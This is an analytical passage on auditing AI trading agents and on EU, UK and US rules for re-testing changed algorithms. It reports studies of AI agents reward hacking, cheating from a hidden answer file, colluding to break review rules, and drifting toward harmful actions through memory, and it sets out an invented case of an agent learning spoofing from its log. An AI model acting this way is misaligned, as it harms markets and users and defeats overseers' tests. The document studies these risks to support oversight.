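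A firm can test statistically whether its supplier is running the model it claims to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that sends 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in fees, and checks whether the replies are unusually improbable for that model. When another model wrote one reply in ten, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. At that rate, a firm running the audit every trading day could get about 17 false alarms a year.

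Such an audit needs a local copy of the claimed model to score the replies, so it cannot be used on models whose weights the supplier keeps private. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which also focuses on models with public weights, warns that a dishonest supplier could recognise specially written test questions and send them to the original model. For a private model, the firm can submit a fixed set of ordinary-looking market snapshots each morning and compare the orders that come back. This comparison would also be more relevant to the firm, because a supplier can change a model without affecting how it trades.

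### Memory that steers later decisions

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software stores text and adds it to later prompts. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), each agent trades three practice rounds and then writes rules for itself, which the software carries forward from period to period. *LiveMACE* (2026) compares pairs of trading accounts that run the same model, with only one account in each pair having a lasting memory. In May, one account with memory repeatedly retrieved its own rule about holding on to slightly losing cryptocurrency positions, kept its ether and missed a rally in another coin. This rule was harmless, but stored text like it can decide a trade.

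Stored feedback can also make an agent behave worse. A model that keeps revising its work in response to feedback can begin to exploit flaws in that feedback, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context reward hacking, and *COBALT* (2026) credits Pan and colleagues, among others, with describing it in 2024. *COBALT* finds that recent models still do this in coding tasks when some test cases are wrong.

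Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise its strategies over three rounds of ordinary software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memories, but only 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. They also wrote 40 short histories, some of them about finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. When given these histories, seven leading models took actions that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without the histories. Telling the models to treat the memories only as reference reduced the figure to 51.4%.

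The decline can be sudden. In a 100-round customer-service simulation, Shao and colleagues saw no deterioration until round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and inferred that refunds earn high ratings. Hall had warned that learning from prompts, like further training, risks adjusting too aggressively to new information.

These comparisons set memory against no memory, so some of the effect might come from having extra text in the prompt. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with neutral memories. The researchers gave eight models 105 professional tasks, along with memories either of mundane events or of a personal trait, such as impatience, that was irrelevant to the task. The neutral memories pushed 5% to 12% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared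 with 38% to 83% for memories of a trait. The content of the memories clearly mattered, although these figures are worst cases because the researchers had refined the tasks to provoke large shifts.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to isolating memory as the cause of joint rule-breaking. Two agents check each other's code, and a rule forbids them from accepting work without its complete log. The logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But accepting usually earns more, and many pairs start doing it. Cahyono saved 45 histories from pairs that had broken the rule twice, 15 for each of three models, and restarted them under different conditions. When the agents read a notice that rewards had ended, pairs still broke the rule in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories reduced this to zero for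 all three.

This setting was not a market. Cahyono also tested two market settings, but even fresh agents did not compete in them, so there was no competitive baseline for comparison. The evidence from language-model traders is weaker. Tran and Yu showed such traders the last 30 periods and a note the traders had written themselves, and only one of nine models in the pricing game punished a rival for undercutting. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's notes are a poor guide to what it will do.

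Results from longer runs can be hard to interpret. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models for 200 simulated days, with and without a daily reminder of their mandate, such as preserving capital. In a crash, the difference in losses between the two versions was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the run as in the first. They attribute this to mandates losing influence as context accumulates. But according to their formula, the version without reminders received only its original instructions and the current day's market data, so its context did not accumulate. Their measure of loss, the largest fall from a previous peak, also can never shrink during a run, so the gap could widen even if the difference in behaviour stayed constant.

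The amount of stored text may matter less than what it contains. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Some runs broke down, with no clear link to how full the model's context was. The survey also warns that software that compresses old context can delete a safety instruction that has not come up for a while. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions a deployed agent that was reliable for weeks, then silently got worse after its memory was compressed again.

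An agent may commit more violations over time because its memory has grown or because its inputs have changed, and counting violations does not show which. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email assistant work through a mailbox from the American energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of it at different stages and tested the model on the same questions with each copy and with no memory. Violations traceable to memory tended to rise as it grew. A trading firm could run the same test on its agent, using a fixed set of market snapshots in place of the questions.

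Replacing an agent's model may not remove a habit if the agent keeps its memory. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) finds that when a new model inherits another model's history, its reasoning shifts towards the earlier model's.

### A log of profitable cancellations

Suppose the market maker in the running example contains a language model with fixed weights. Software logs each day's orders and profit, and every morning's prompt includes the logs from the five most profitable of the last 60 days. At first the log is empty and the agent quotes honestly. This is plausible because in Nandi and colleagues' sessions with language models, the only conduct alerts were for agents trading with themselves.

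In this invented example, prices moved sharply on 12 of the 60 days. On those days the agent often placed a large bid and cancelled it seconds later because the price had moved. Volatile days also have the widest spreads and the largest profits and losses, so four of the five best days are among the 12. Large cancelled bids therefore appear on 20% of all days but on 80% of the days in the prompt, even if none of them misled anyone.

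The agent has shares to sell on a calm morning. The examples in its prompt pair large cancelled bids with good results, so it places a large bid with no honest purpose and cancels it after the sale. If the day is profitable enough, it is added to the prompt too and may displace the one example without such bids. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this kind of cycle error reproduction, in which an error in memory shapes new experience and the agent's summary of that experience repeats the error. One very profitable day might be enough to reinforce a pattern through the log, whereas retraining takes many attempts.

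None of these studies tested this exact case, and the evidence on how likely it is is mixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten word games in a row, keeping their memory between games. Once a model had read a hidden file containing the answer, it almost always cheated again. Some of this repetition may have occurred only because certain runs were prone to cheating from the start. The format of the log probably matters too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes examples, which set a pattern for a model to continue, from documents, which contain claims for it to assess. Past orders logged in the agent's own format look like examples.

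Sonnet 5.5 refused in all 240 rounds when Nandi and colleagues asked it to devise spoofing schedules that would evade surveillance, so a model may recognise a spoofing pattern and avoid it. But they stated their aim openly in the request, while the log contains only orders and profits.

The firm could test this by running the calm-morning snapshot many times with the real log, with no log, and with a log of five days chosen at random. If the large cancelled bids appear only with the real log, choosing the best days taught the agent the pattern.

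### Why a learned memory differs from ordinary state

Every trading algorithm acts differently in different states. A hand-written market maker, for example, lowers its quotes when it holds too many shares, but this does not make it a new algorithm. Similarly, an agent with fixed weights remains the same agent when new market conditions or new competitors change its behaviour. It has learned nothing, and the remedy is to test it in a wider range of markets. The same reasoning would treat a log as just another input, so the agent would remain the same whatever its log contained.

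Memory is different because of how the software updates it. Write the agent's action as a = π(o, m), where o is what it observes and m is what it has stored. After each trade, the software updates the store using the result r:

m′ = f(m, o, a, r)

If m is the number of shares held, f only updates a count. Buying 100 shares adds 100, whether or not the purchase was profitable. A programmer decided how that number affects the quotes, and a tester can try every value within the position limit. If m is instead a log of the best days, f keeps whatever came before a profit, much as a training step does. The stored text can then guide what the model does in a given situation, as a policy does, and the agent might produce too many different logs for anyone to test them all. Shao and colleagues therefore treat the model, memory, tools and workflow as parts of the policy that experience can change.

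Another problem with the objection is that it would apply to the agent retrained every night. That agent's weights are stored numbers that a program updates from results, so one could describe the agent as a single unchanging program with its weights as part of its state. Few people would accept that the original test covers every version of that program.

The distinction between the two kinds of memory is not sharp. An algorithm that keeps a running average of volatility also stores something from experience, but the average is a single number with a fixed role. Erasing the memory while holding the market data constant helps to identify the cause, as it did in Cahyono's experiment. It doesn't show whether the agent needs new tests, because deleting a share count would change the quotes too. The need for new tests depends on whether earlier tests covered the conduct that disappears with the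 memory.

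## European and UK rules on changing a trading algorithm

In the EU and the UK, a firm's duty to re-test an agent depends mainly on the size of the change. The duty comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which details what MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires of firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and its articles on testing and change have the same wording in both places. They refer to a "substantial update", a "material update" and a "material change", but the Commission did not define these terms. If an agent changes a little every night, whether the firm must re-test it depends largely on how these terms are interpreted.

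### The articles a changed model meets

Under Article 5, a firm must have "clearly delineated methodologies to develop and test" an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. These methods must ensure that the algorithm does nothing unintended, follows the trading venue's rules, and copes with stressed markets without adding to the disorder. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or update. The firm must also record every material change to its trading software, including when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

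Article 5 is less demanding about changes than it first appears. It requires a firm to have a testing method before an update, but the only sentence that expressly orders "further testing" concerns substantial changes to the trading system or to its access to the venue, and does not mention a change to the algorithm alone. A firm could hardly defend having a method and not using it, since the method has to ensure that the algorithm behaves. Still, the drafting suggests that lawmakers were thinking more about new software and new connections than about new weights. The duty to record the person who made a change suggests the same, because in the running example a scheduled job changes the agent when no staff are at work.

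Article 6 requires a conformance test before deployment or a material update. The firm checks that the algorithm works with the exchange's matching logic, the procedure that pairs buyers with sellers, and that it reads the exchange's data correctly. The test detects orders in the wrong format but not spoofing, which consists of valid orders and cancellations. Retraining will seldom change the test result.

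Under article 7, firms must do most of their article 5 testing in an environment separate from their production environment, which is the hardware, software and data they use for live trading. The firm in the example could comply, because each night's version exists for several hours before it trades. A firm whose agent learns online cannot comply in the same way, because the agent's new versions first appear in production.

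Article 7 leaves gaps in testing for manipulation. It doesn't require the test environment to reproduce other traders' reactions, without which a tester cannot see how a large bid affects the market. It also doesn't require firms to use that environment to test compliance with the venue's rules, one of article 5's criteria. Exchanges commonly ban manipulation in their rulebooks, so a spoofing agent would most plainly fail this criterion. Article 8 also requires firms to set limits on matters such as order value and positions before deployment.

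Article 11 governs changes to a live algorithm. A designated person must review any "proposed material change to the production environment" in advance, and the depth of the review must be "proportionate to the magnitude of the proposed change". The firm also needs procedures for telling the responsible traders and its compliance and risk staff about any change in how its systems function, material or not.

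Matching the depth of review to the size of the change suits scheduled retraining fairly well. A reviewer could spend a few minutes on the test report for a small update and much longer on a large one. But article 11 requires only a review, and the reviewer needs a way to judge an update's size other than counting changed lines of code. Article 11 fits online updates badly because nobody proposes them before they happen.

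Article 9 requires each firm to review and validate its algorithms, governance and compliance with MiFID II once a year, even if it has changed nothing. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. This review could catch drift caused by new market conditions or by an agent's memory.

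But in the example, about 250 versions of the agent trade in the year between one report and the next. The annual stress test checks whether the firm's systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, so an agent that had learned to spoof could easily pass it. Other articles require firms to monitor their live trading, which gives them a better chance of noticing the spoofing.

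### How ESMA interprets a material change

National regulators enforce RTS 6 in the EU, but they have not all supervised it in the same way. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates them, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* on 26 February 2026 to help narrow the differences. The briefing defines both "material change" and "substantial update" as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. A modification can therefore meet the definition without proof that it changed the algorithm's behaviour.

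ESMA gives examples of changes after which a firm should consider retesting an algorithm. They include changes to its decision rules, order execution, instruments or venues, risk controls, and outside suppliers and data feeds. The last example, listed under adaptive capabilities, is "retraining or modifying machine learning components".

ESMA doesn't make clear how firmly it expects firms to act on this list. It says that testing "is required" after each material change, and that firms must timestamp, approve and record all such changes. Yet it introduces the list by saying that good practice "would be to consider retesting". Read literally, that wording would allow a firm to decide against re-testing after every retraining, as long as it considered it each time. The two passages are consistent if the list contains changes that are likely to be material, and the firm must decide whether a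 particular retraining is material and test it if it is. However, ESMA doesn't explain the list that way, and its own definition would already make nearly every retraining material.

ESMA also says firms should manage the risk that minor recalibrations "could accumulate over time" into a material change that nobody has tested. This warning appears in the guidance on testing and again in the guidance on AI, and it closely fits the nightly agent. But ESMA doesn't suggest how a firm should measure the accumulation or how much is too much.

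ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and relies on existing provisions. It wants national regulators to examine how firms take account of AI in their annual self-assessments. Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This is harder for an agent whose weights change every morning, because last month's explanation may no longer be true. The EU's AI Act adds little here, because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

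ESMA's briefing treats a machine-learning model as part of algorithmic trading if it influences how an algorithm sets the terms of an order, even when the model has no direct role in execution. This makes it harder for a firm to leave a price-forecasting model out of its tests on the grounds that most of article 5 covers only algorithms "leading to order execution". A signal that only alerts a human trader falls outside algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. ESMA's broad view matters because learned forecasts are much more common in trading than agents that choose their own orders.

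ESMA holds a firm that rents its model from a supplier "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, and expects the firm's contracts to give it enough information to prove that it complies. A firm with a duty to re-test after a supplier's update has to know that the update happened, and suppliers do not always announce updates. If one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, ESMA considers the executing firm to be trading by algorithm too, so responsibility can fall on a firm that had no part in building the agent. Brokers that let customers connect their own agents may therefore have to answer for models that the customers can change at will.

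In its announcement, ESMA (2026) called the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool" and said it might update it. Unlike ESMA's formal guidelines, the briefing does not oblige national regulators to comply or explain why they do not. It still matters in practice because ESMA encourages regulators to use it when they authorise and inspect firms, and a firm that ignores it can expect questions. But a regulator that wanted to penalise a firm for releasing an untested version would have to prove a breach of RTS 6 itself.

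### How UK firms define it

ESMA's briefing has no official standing in the UK, so firms there write their own definitions of a material change under the FCA's supervision. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) describes how ten principal trading firms of various sizes did this. For the review, supervisors read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment and validation report, requested further data and met the firms.

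Most of the ten firms had a clear, documented definition of a material change and a formal process for applying it across the business. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. Some also looked back for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Looking back would be especially useful for a learning agent, since the easiest mistake is to approve a long series of updates without scrutiny because each one looks trivial.

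In other cases, the FCA found that firms had not clearly documented what counted as a material change, or gave their boards no information about deployments. Some had out-of-date policies or unclear testing procedures. Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor to test them in simulation, and some of these firms had a limited understanding of how the vendor had developed them. The FCA doesn't report how many firms had each weakness, and counts from a sample of ten would be weak evidence about the whole industry.

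The most telling finding on manipulation is that some firms focused their testing on whether an algorithm worked properly, and considered conduct risks more thoroughly in surveillance after the trades. Such a firm could follow its own policy and re-test its agent every night without checking whether the agent had begun to spoof. The FCA told firms to consider conduct throughout development and testing. Compliance staff at some firms also lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how an algorithm traded.

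The review created no new requirements. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and asked some for attestations, formal statements from a firm that it has done, or will do, what the regulator expects. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, puts the number of firms asked for attestations at two. The FCA's published findings do not cover how the ten firms classify retraining, which is the point that matters most for a learning agent.

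The UK does not appear to have replaced RTS 6 or proposed to replace it. The government's online text, up to date to June 2026, still contains the articles on self-assessment and change, although it does not show amendments that the financial regulators make themselves. The FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), which sets out the regulators' plans as of May, lists wholesale market reforms in areas such as short selling, benchmarks and transaction reporting, but none to the rules for trading algorithms. The main proposals in the FCA's July consultation on share trading, *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), concern the publication of quotes and trades, and what exchanges should do during an outage. The consultation closed on 16 October, and the FCA aims to publish final rules in the first half of 2027.

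A broader review could still cover RTS 6. In *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (March 2026), the FCA promised to review its conduct rules for wholesale markets and propose changes where they had not worked as intended. It also planned to ask principal trading firms how they test and oversee AI. Their answers could show whether the firms' definitions of a material change work for models that learn.

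### Whether each nightly retraining is a material change

Taken literally, ESMA's definition makes every nightly retraining in the running example a material change, because retraining is meant to change the agent's behaviour. The firm would then have to test each version, run the conformance checks and have a designated person sign it off, all between the close and the next morning's open. If each sign-off took half an hour, sign-offs would take 125 hours a year for one agent trading one stock.

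This interpretation makes the word "substantial" almost redundant. Correcting a rounding error may also alter an algorithm's behaviour, and few people would call that a substantial update. Article 11 limits the burden by letting the depth of the review vary with the size of the change, but Articles 5 and 6 have no equivalent wording. ESMA accepts that testing should be proportionate, but to the complexity of the firm's business, not to the size of the update.

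A firm might argue that retraining does not change its algorithm. ESMA describes an algorithm as a "computerised set of instructions or rules", and the instructions for training and running the agent are the same every night. Article 5 requires records of changes to "software", and the firm could argue that the weights are numbers the software calculates rather than part of the software. On this view, the firm tested and approved an agent that retrains itself, and new weights are that agent's output.

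This is the weakest of the interpretations. ESMA describes the instructions or rules as determining an order's parameters, and in this agent those parameters depend heavily on the weights. ESMA also lists retraining by name. Even if a regulator accepted the argument, the firm would need to have tested what it claims to have approved, by running the whole routine for many simulated nights in a market that reacts to the agent's orders and checking the resulting versions. The firm in the example has not done this.

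Another possible test is how much each retraining changed the agent's conduct. This gives "substantial" its ordinary meaning and matches article 11's focus on magnitude, but the result depends on which earlier version the firm uses for comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm runs every version on the same 1,000 recorded market situations and treats a retraining as material if the orders differ in more than 10% of them. Each version differs from the previous night's in 1%. Compared with its immediate predecessor, no version ever comes near the threshold, so the firm never tests again. Now compare each version with the tested baseline. If each night's changes fall on situations at random, and none of them happens to restore the baseline's order, the share of situations with a different order after n nights is

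1 − (0.99)^n

This share passes 10% on the 11th night and reaches 45% after 60 nights. Real changes would partly cancel each other out, so the agent would probably move away from the baseline more slowly. But comparing each version only with the one before it would hide the movement completely.

RTS 6 does not specify which earlier version a firm should compare a new version with. ESMA's warning about accumulated recalibrations makes sense only if firms compare with the last version they tested, and this seems the most defensible way to apply the rules to the nightly agent. The firm would then have to measure every version, but run the full tests only when the agent has changed enough since the last tested version. This approach still carries legal risk, because a national regulator could insist on ESMA's literal definition, and only the courts can settle what the regulation means.

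These interpretations all apply only when something counts as a modification. An engineer's edit to a prompt clearly does. Text that the agent's own software adds to its memory after a profitable day is harder to classify, because no one decided to add it. A change in how other traders react does not modify the agent. If such a change leads to manipulation, it does not trigger the duty to test after a material change, so the firm has to catch the problem through its annual review or live monitoring.

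### Whether the existing rules are enough

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl think that rules built around fixed algorithms fail when an algorithm teaches itself, and they propose duties that cover the whole life cycle of an AI trading system. FMSB disagrees and considers many of the risks "already well-managed" through the controls on algorithmic trading and through model risk management, the procedures by which firms check, approve and track their models. It calls the official guidance on model risk "technology-agnostic", meaning that it applies equally to learned models and older statistical ones. It also warns that separate rules for AI would have to define how AI differs from other techniques, and that technical change could soon make the definition obsolete.

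FMSB is right that RTS 6 applies whatever technique an algorithm uses. Its articles cover a neural network in the same way as a hand-written rule, and ESMA did not need new legislation to apply them to retraining. The life-cycle argument is also weaker against RTS 6 than it would be against a rule that stopped applying at release, since firms already have to validate their algorithms every year and monitor them in between.

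Model risk guidance is a less convincing answer for the firms most likely to run such agents. The documents FMSB cites come from US and UK bank supervisors, and the UK one is expressly a set of principles for banks. The ten firms in the FCA's review were principal trading firms. They may choose to follow the same principles, but FMSB's argument holds only if they have some obligation to do so.

FMSB also holds that an AI model's risk comes from the scope and complexity of its task, not from the technique. Scope and complexity do not describe how often the model changes. Over 250 retrainings, a simple model with a narrow task can drift far from the policy the firm tested, while a complex model with fixed weights keeps its tested policy. A control framework that sorts models only by scope and complexity could therefore treat an agent retrained nightly the same as an identical agent that never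 learns.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. FMSB writes about the models its members use now, and it concedes that the scale or novelty of a new use could outpace particular safeguards. Azzutti and colleagues are concerned with agents that keep learning by themselves. The existing duties can work for a model that a firm retrains on a schedule, and the main thing missing is a threshold agreed between the firm and its regulator.

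Continuous learning is a harder case for FMSB's position. Articles 5, 6 and 11 require a firm to act before an update or a proposed change, and an agent that learns continuously has no such moment after its first day of trading. A strict regulator could answer that RTS 6 has no gap here because it effectively prohibits such agents. Article 5 requires methods that ensure an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, ESMA says algorithms must be testable and controllable, and a firm cannot test versions that do not yet exist. This reading is reasonable, but regulators who hold it should say so openly, because a firm could equally read the same articles as requiring one test before the first day of trading and an annual review after that.

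To find out how much this matters in practice, the FCA and its European counterparts could ask each firm how many times in the past year it retrained a model that affects its orders, how many of those retrainings it classed as material, and how many of the new versions it tested before they traded. If firms already test most versions, as FMSB's account of well-managed risk suggests, the rules may need only a clearer definition of "material". If firms class almost no retrainings as material and test only the first version, the duty to re-test has little effect on learning models.

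## United States rules on changing a trading algorithm

The United States has no single counterpart to RTS 6. A firm's duties when its algorithm changes depend on what it trades and what kind of firm it is. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares, together with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for its member brokers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and bank supervisors publish guidance on the models that banks use. None of their main rules on automated trading expressly requires a trading firm to re-test an algorithm each time it changes. The CFTC proposed such a requirement in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

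### The Market Access Rule

Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders to a trading venue. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) defines this access mainly as what a firm gets by belonging to an exchange or subscribing to an alternative trading system, which matches orders without being an exchange. The rule covers a dealer's trading with its own money, so it would apply to the market maker in the running example if the firm were a registered dealer and an exchange member. It also covers trading that customers direct themselves through a broker's connection, so a broker that lets customers attach their own agents is responsible for controls on those agents' orders.

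A firm under the rule must maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access. The financial ones must stop erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. Others must be reasonably designed to ensure that the firm complies with all regulatory requirements, including the bans on manipulation. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* accordingly mentions supervisory reviews for "potentially manipulative trading patterns".

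The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) mainly regulates the controls around an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. It does not define a change to an algorithm or say when a firm must test one again. At least once a year, a firm must review how effective its controls are, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. About 250 versions of the nightly agent would trade between certifications. The caps on order size could work all year while the agent learned to spoof within them, so the annual review would miss the problem unless it also examined how well the firm looks for manipulation.

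### Knight Capital

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, after a software release went wrong (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.

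In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function it meant to delete at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

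The SEC found several breaches, including a lack of procedures to "ensure the orderly deployment of new code". The Market Access Rule has no specific provision on deploying code, so the SEC derived a duty of change control from the rule's general requirement for reasonably designed controls. The SEC could use the same reasoning against a firm that released retrained models without checking them. But Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court examined the reasoning. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

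The case shows that approving a release is not enough, because the software that trades may differ from what the firm approved. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have exposed the mistake. The nightly agent needs the same check, since a failed transfer could leave one server quoting with yesterday's weights and another with today's. Power Peg also shows why a firm should re-test a component after changing code that the component relies on, even if the firm doesn't expect to use it.

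Knight's failure is much less relevant to learned manipulation. A retrained agent can be installed correctly on every server and still spoof. Knight's orders were a mistake by its own standards and lost it a great deal of money, whereas a successful spoof makes money and so would not trip a loss limit. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That control could not be applied to an agent that decides for itself what to trade, because there is no incoming customer order to compare.

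### Regulation SCI and FINRA's supervision rules

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) requires reports to the SEC about material system changes. It applies mainly to exchanges, other self-regulatory organisations and alternative trading systems. FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* (2015) notes that it does not cover brokers' algorithmic trading, although the SEC said when adopting it that it might later consider extending it to brokers. A market maker therefore has no duty under the regulation to report that it has retrained its agent, even though the exchange receiving the agent's orders must report material changes to its matching system. The regulation's main purpose is to keep technology reliable, not to prevent manipulation by traders.

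FINRA's own rules apply more directly to the agent. Rule 3110 requires members to supervise their business, and the 2015 guidance, Regulatory Notice 15-09, explains what this means for algorithms. Firms must have suitable procedures for reviewing and testing every algorithm they use, covering development, deployment and monitoring after release. Most of the notice's further detail lists practices that firms "should consider", and FINRA says the right approach varies between firms.

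FINRA's suggested process for changes resembles the European one. A firm tracks material changes to its code, reviews the test results and obtains approvals that suit the scope of the change. It validates materially changed code in more than one way before release, keeps testing independent of the developers, and archives old versions in retrievable form. FINRA does not define "material", and it describes these changes mostly in terms of code. A firm could therefore argue, as under RTS 6, that new weights are not a software change. The argument is weak here too, because FINRA separately tells firms to review trading after a strategy "has been changed".

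Two of FINRA's suggestions are awkward to apply to an agent that retrains every night. The first is to release a new strategy at limited size where feasible, and to increase the size only as results are confirmed. The second is to supervise an account more closely after deploying new code, including through real-time monitoring. If a firm treated each night's version as new, every version would be replaced after one day at limited size, and the closer supervision would never end. The firm could reasonably make real-time monitoring permanent, but it would need another way to decide how much each version may trade.

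FINRA's rules cover manipulation as well as malfunction. Rule 5210 bans spoofing by requiring a firm to believe that each quotation it publishes is a genuine bid or offer. Rule 6140 bans buying at successively higher prices in order to create a false appearance of activity or improperly influence the price. In simulation, one agent learned to buy in 20 small steps and then sell everything at once, which would produce the kind of trades that Rule 6140 describes. But the rule also requires a manipulative purpose, which is as hard to establish for a learned strategy as intent is.

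A self-trade occurs when two orders from the same firm unintentionally trade with each other. FINRA requires firms to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or related ones. This duty applies even if nobody intended the trades, so it suits a language-model agent that repeatedly trades with itself by accident. A similar duty for learned spoofing would require a firm to detect and stop particular sequences of orders, without anyone having to establish what the agent intended.

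General supervision duties already partly cover this. Even if the authorities could not prove that a firm intended to spoof, FINRA could ask whether the firm had adequate procedures for testing its agent and reviewing its trading. But the "reasonable" standard gives firms little guidance on how often to test. In October 2025, FINRA's web page on algorithmic trading still directed firms to Rule 3110 and the same kinds of practices FINRA had suggested ten years earlier.

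FINRA also requires some of the people behind trading algorithms to register, under a rule the SEC approved in April 2016. According to the law firm McDermott, the rule covers staff who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading strategy, and those who supervise that work day to day. They must meet the continuing education requirements for securities traders. Registration makes it more likely that someone who understands the trading rules designed the nightly routine. But it applies only to people, not to the routine itself, and it doesn't require a test of what the routine produces.

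### Regulation AT and the principles that replaced it

The closest US counterpart to RTS 6 was the CFTC's proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have applied to certain firms that trade futures by algorithm, including some that hold no customer money and had never had to register with the CFTC. The 2015 proposal would have required these firms to test all algorithmic trading code and related systems, and "any changes to such code and systems", before using them. Firms would have had to test both internally and on each exchange where the algorithm was to trade.

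The CFTC had earlier asked the industry how to tell a major modification from a minor one. The Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade body, and the exchange operator CME replied that objective criteria would be hard to set. KCG, formed when Knight Capital's parent merged with another trading firm, warned that overly burdensome testing could discourage firms from improving their systems. Another commenter thought broad testing requirements would lead firms to define "change" narrowly.

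The proposal avoided much of this difficulty by applying the duty to every change and letting firms decide how to test, so a firm could have run a short test after a small change and a long one after a large change. For the nightly agent, this would have been clearer than RTS 6, under which the firm must first decide whether retraining is substantial. However, the proposal would have covered retraining only if "related systems" were interpreted to include the model's weights.

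Other parts of the proposal suited learning agents less well. Firms would have kept an audit trail of material changes to their source code, showing who made each change, when and why. Retraining would not have appeared in this record. The proposal also called for regular backtests on historical data, which tend to miss spoofing. It would have required real-time alerts when an algorithm's orders departed from the algorithm's design, which would have been more useful if the firm could describe that design in terms of conduct.

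The proposal was aimed mainly at malfunctions, but it also addressed misconduct. It would have required firms to have procedures to ensure that their systems complied with the Commodity Exchange Act, which contains the anti-spoofing clause, and to have staff who knew the law review those systems.

The CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT in June 2020. In its Federal Register notice (2020), it rejected in particular the registration of more trading firms, the power to obtain source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required risk controls. The requirement to test after changes was not one of the main grounds for withdrawal, but the CFTC dropped it with the rest of the proposal.

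Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while markets and technology moved on. The source-code audit trail would already need rewriting for models that learn, which supports his argument. But the duty to test any change could have remained useful through several generations of technology. Commissioner Brian Quintenz argued that exchanges and firms already had strong reasons to control the risks. His argument is persuasive for accidents like Knight's, where the firm bears much of the loss, but much less so for spoofing, which can be profitable until someone detects it.

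The CFTC proposed three "risk principles" for electronic trading on the day it withdrew Regulation AT, and later adopted them. They apply to futures exchanges, which must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions and system anomalies, apply risk controls to electronic orders before they trade, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Tarbert's examples of disruption were floods of messages, mistyped orders and a market maker that suddenly stops quoting. An exchange may require its members to test their systems, but the principles do not require trading firms to re-test a changed algorithm.

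Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against both decisions, doubted that the principles required anything new of exchanges. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when message traffic in Eurodollar futures reportedly rose tenfold and the exchange responded by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders. An exchange can deal with excessive traffic this way because it sees every message. It cannot observe a firm's retraining in the same way, so it can respond only to the resulting orders.

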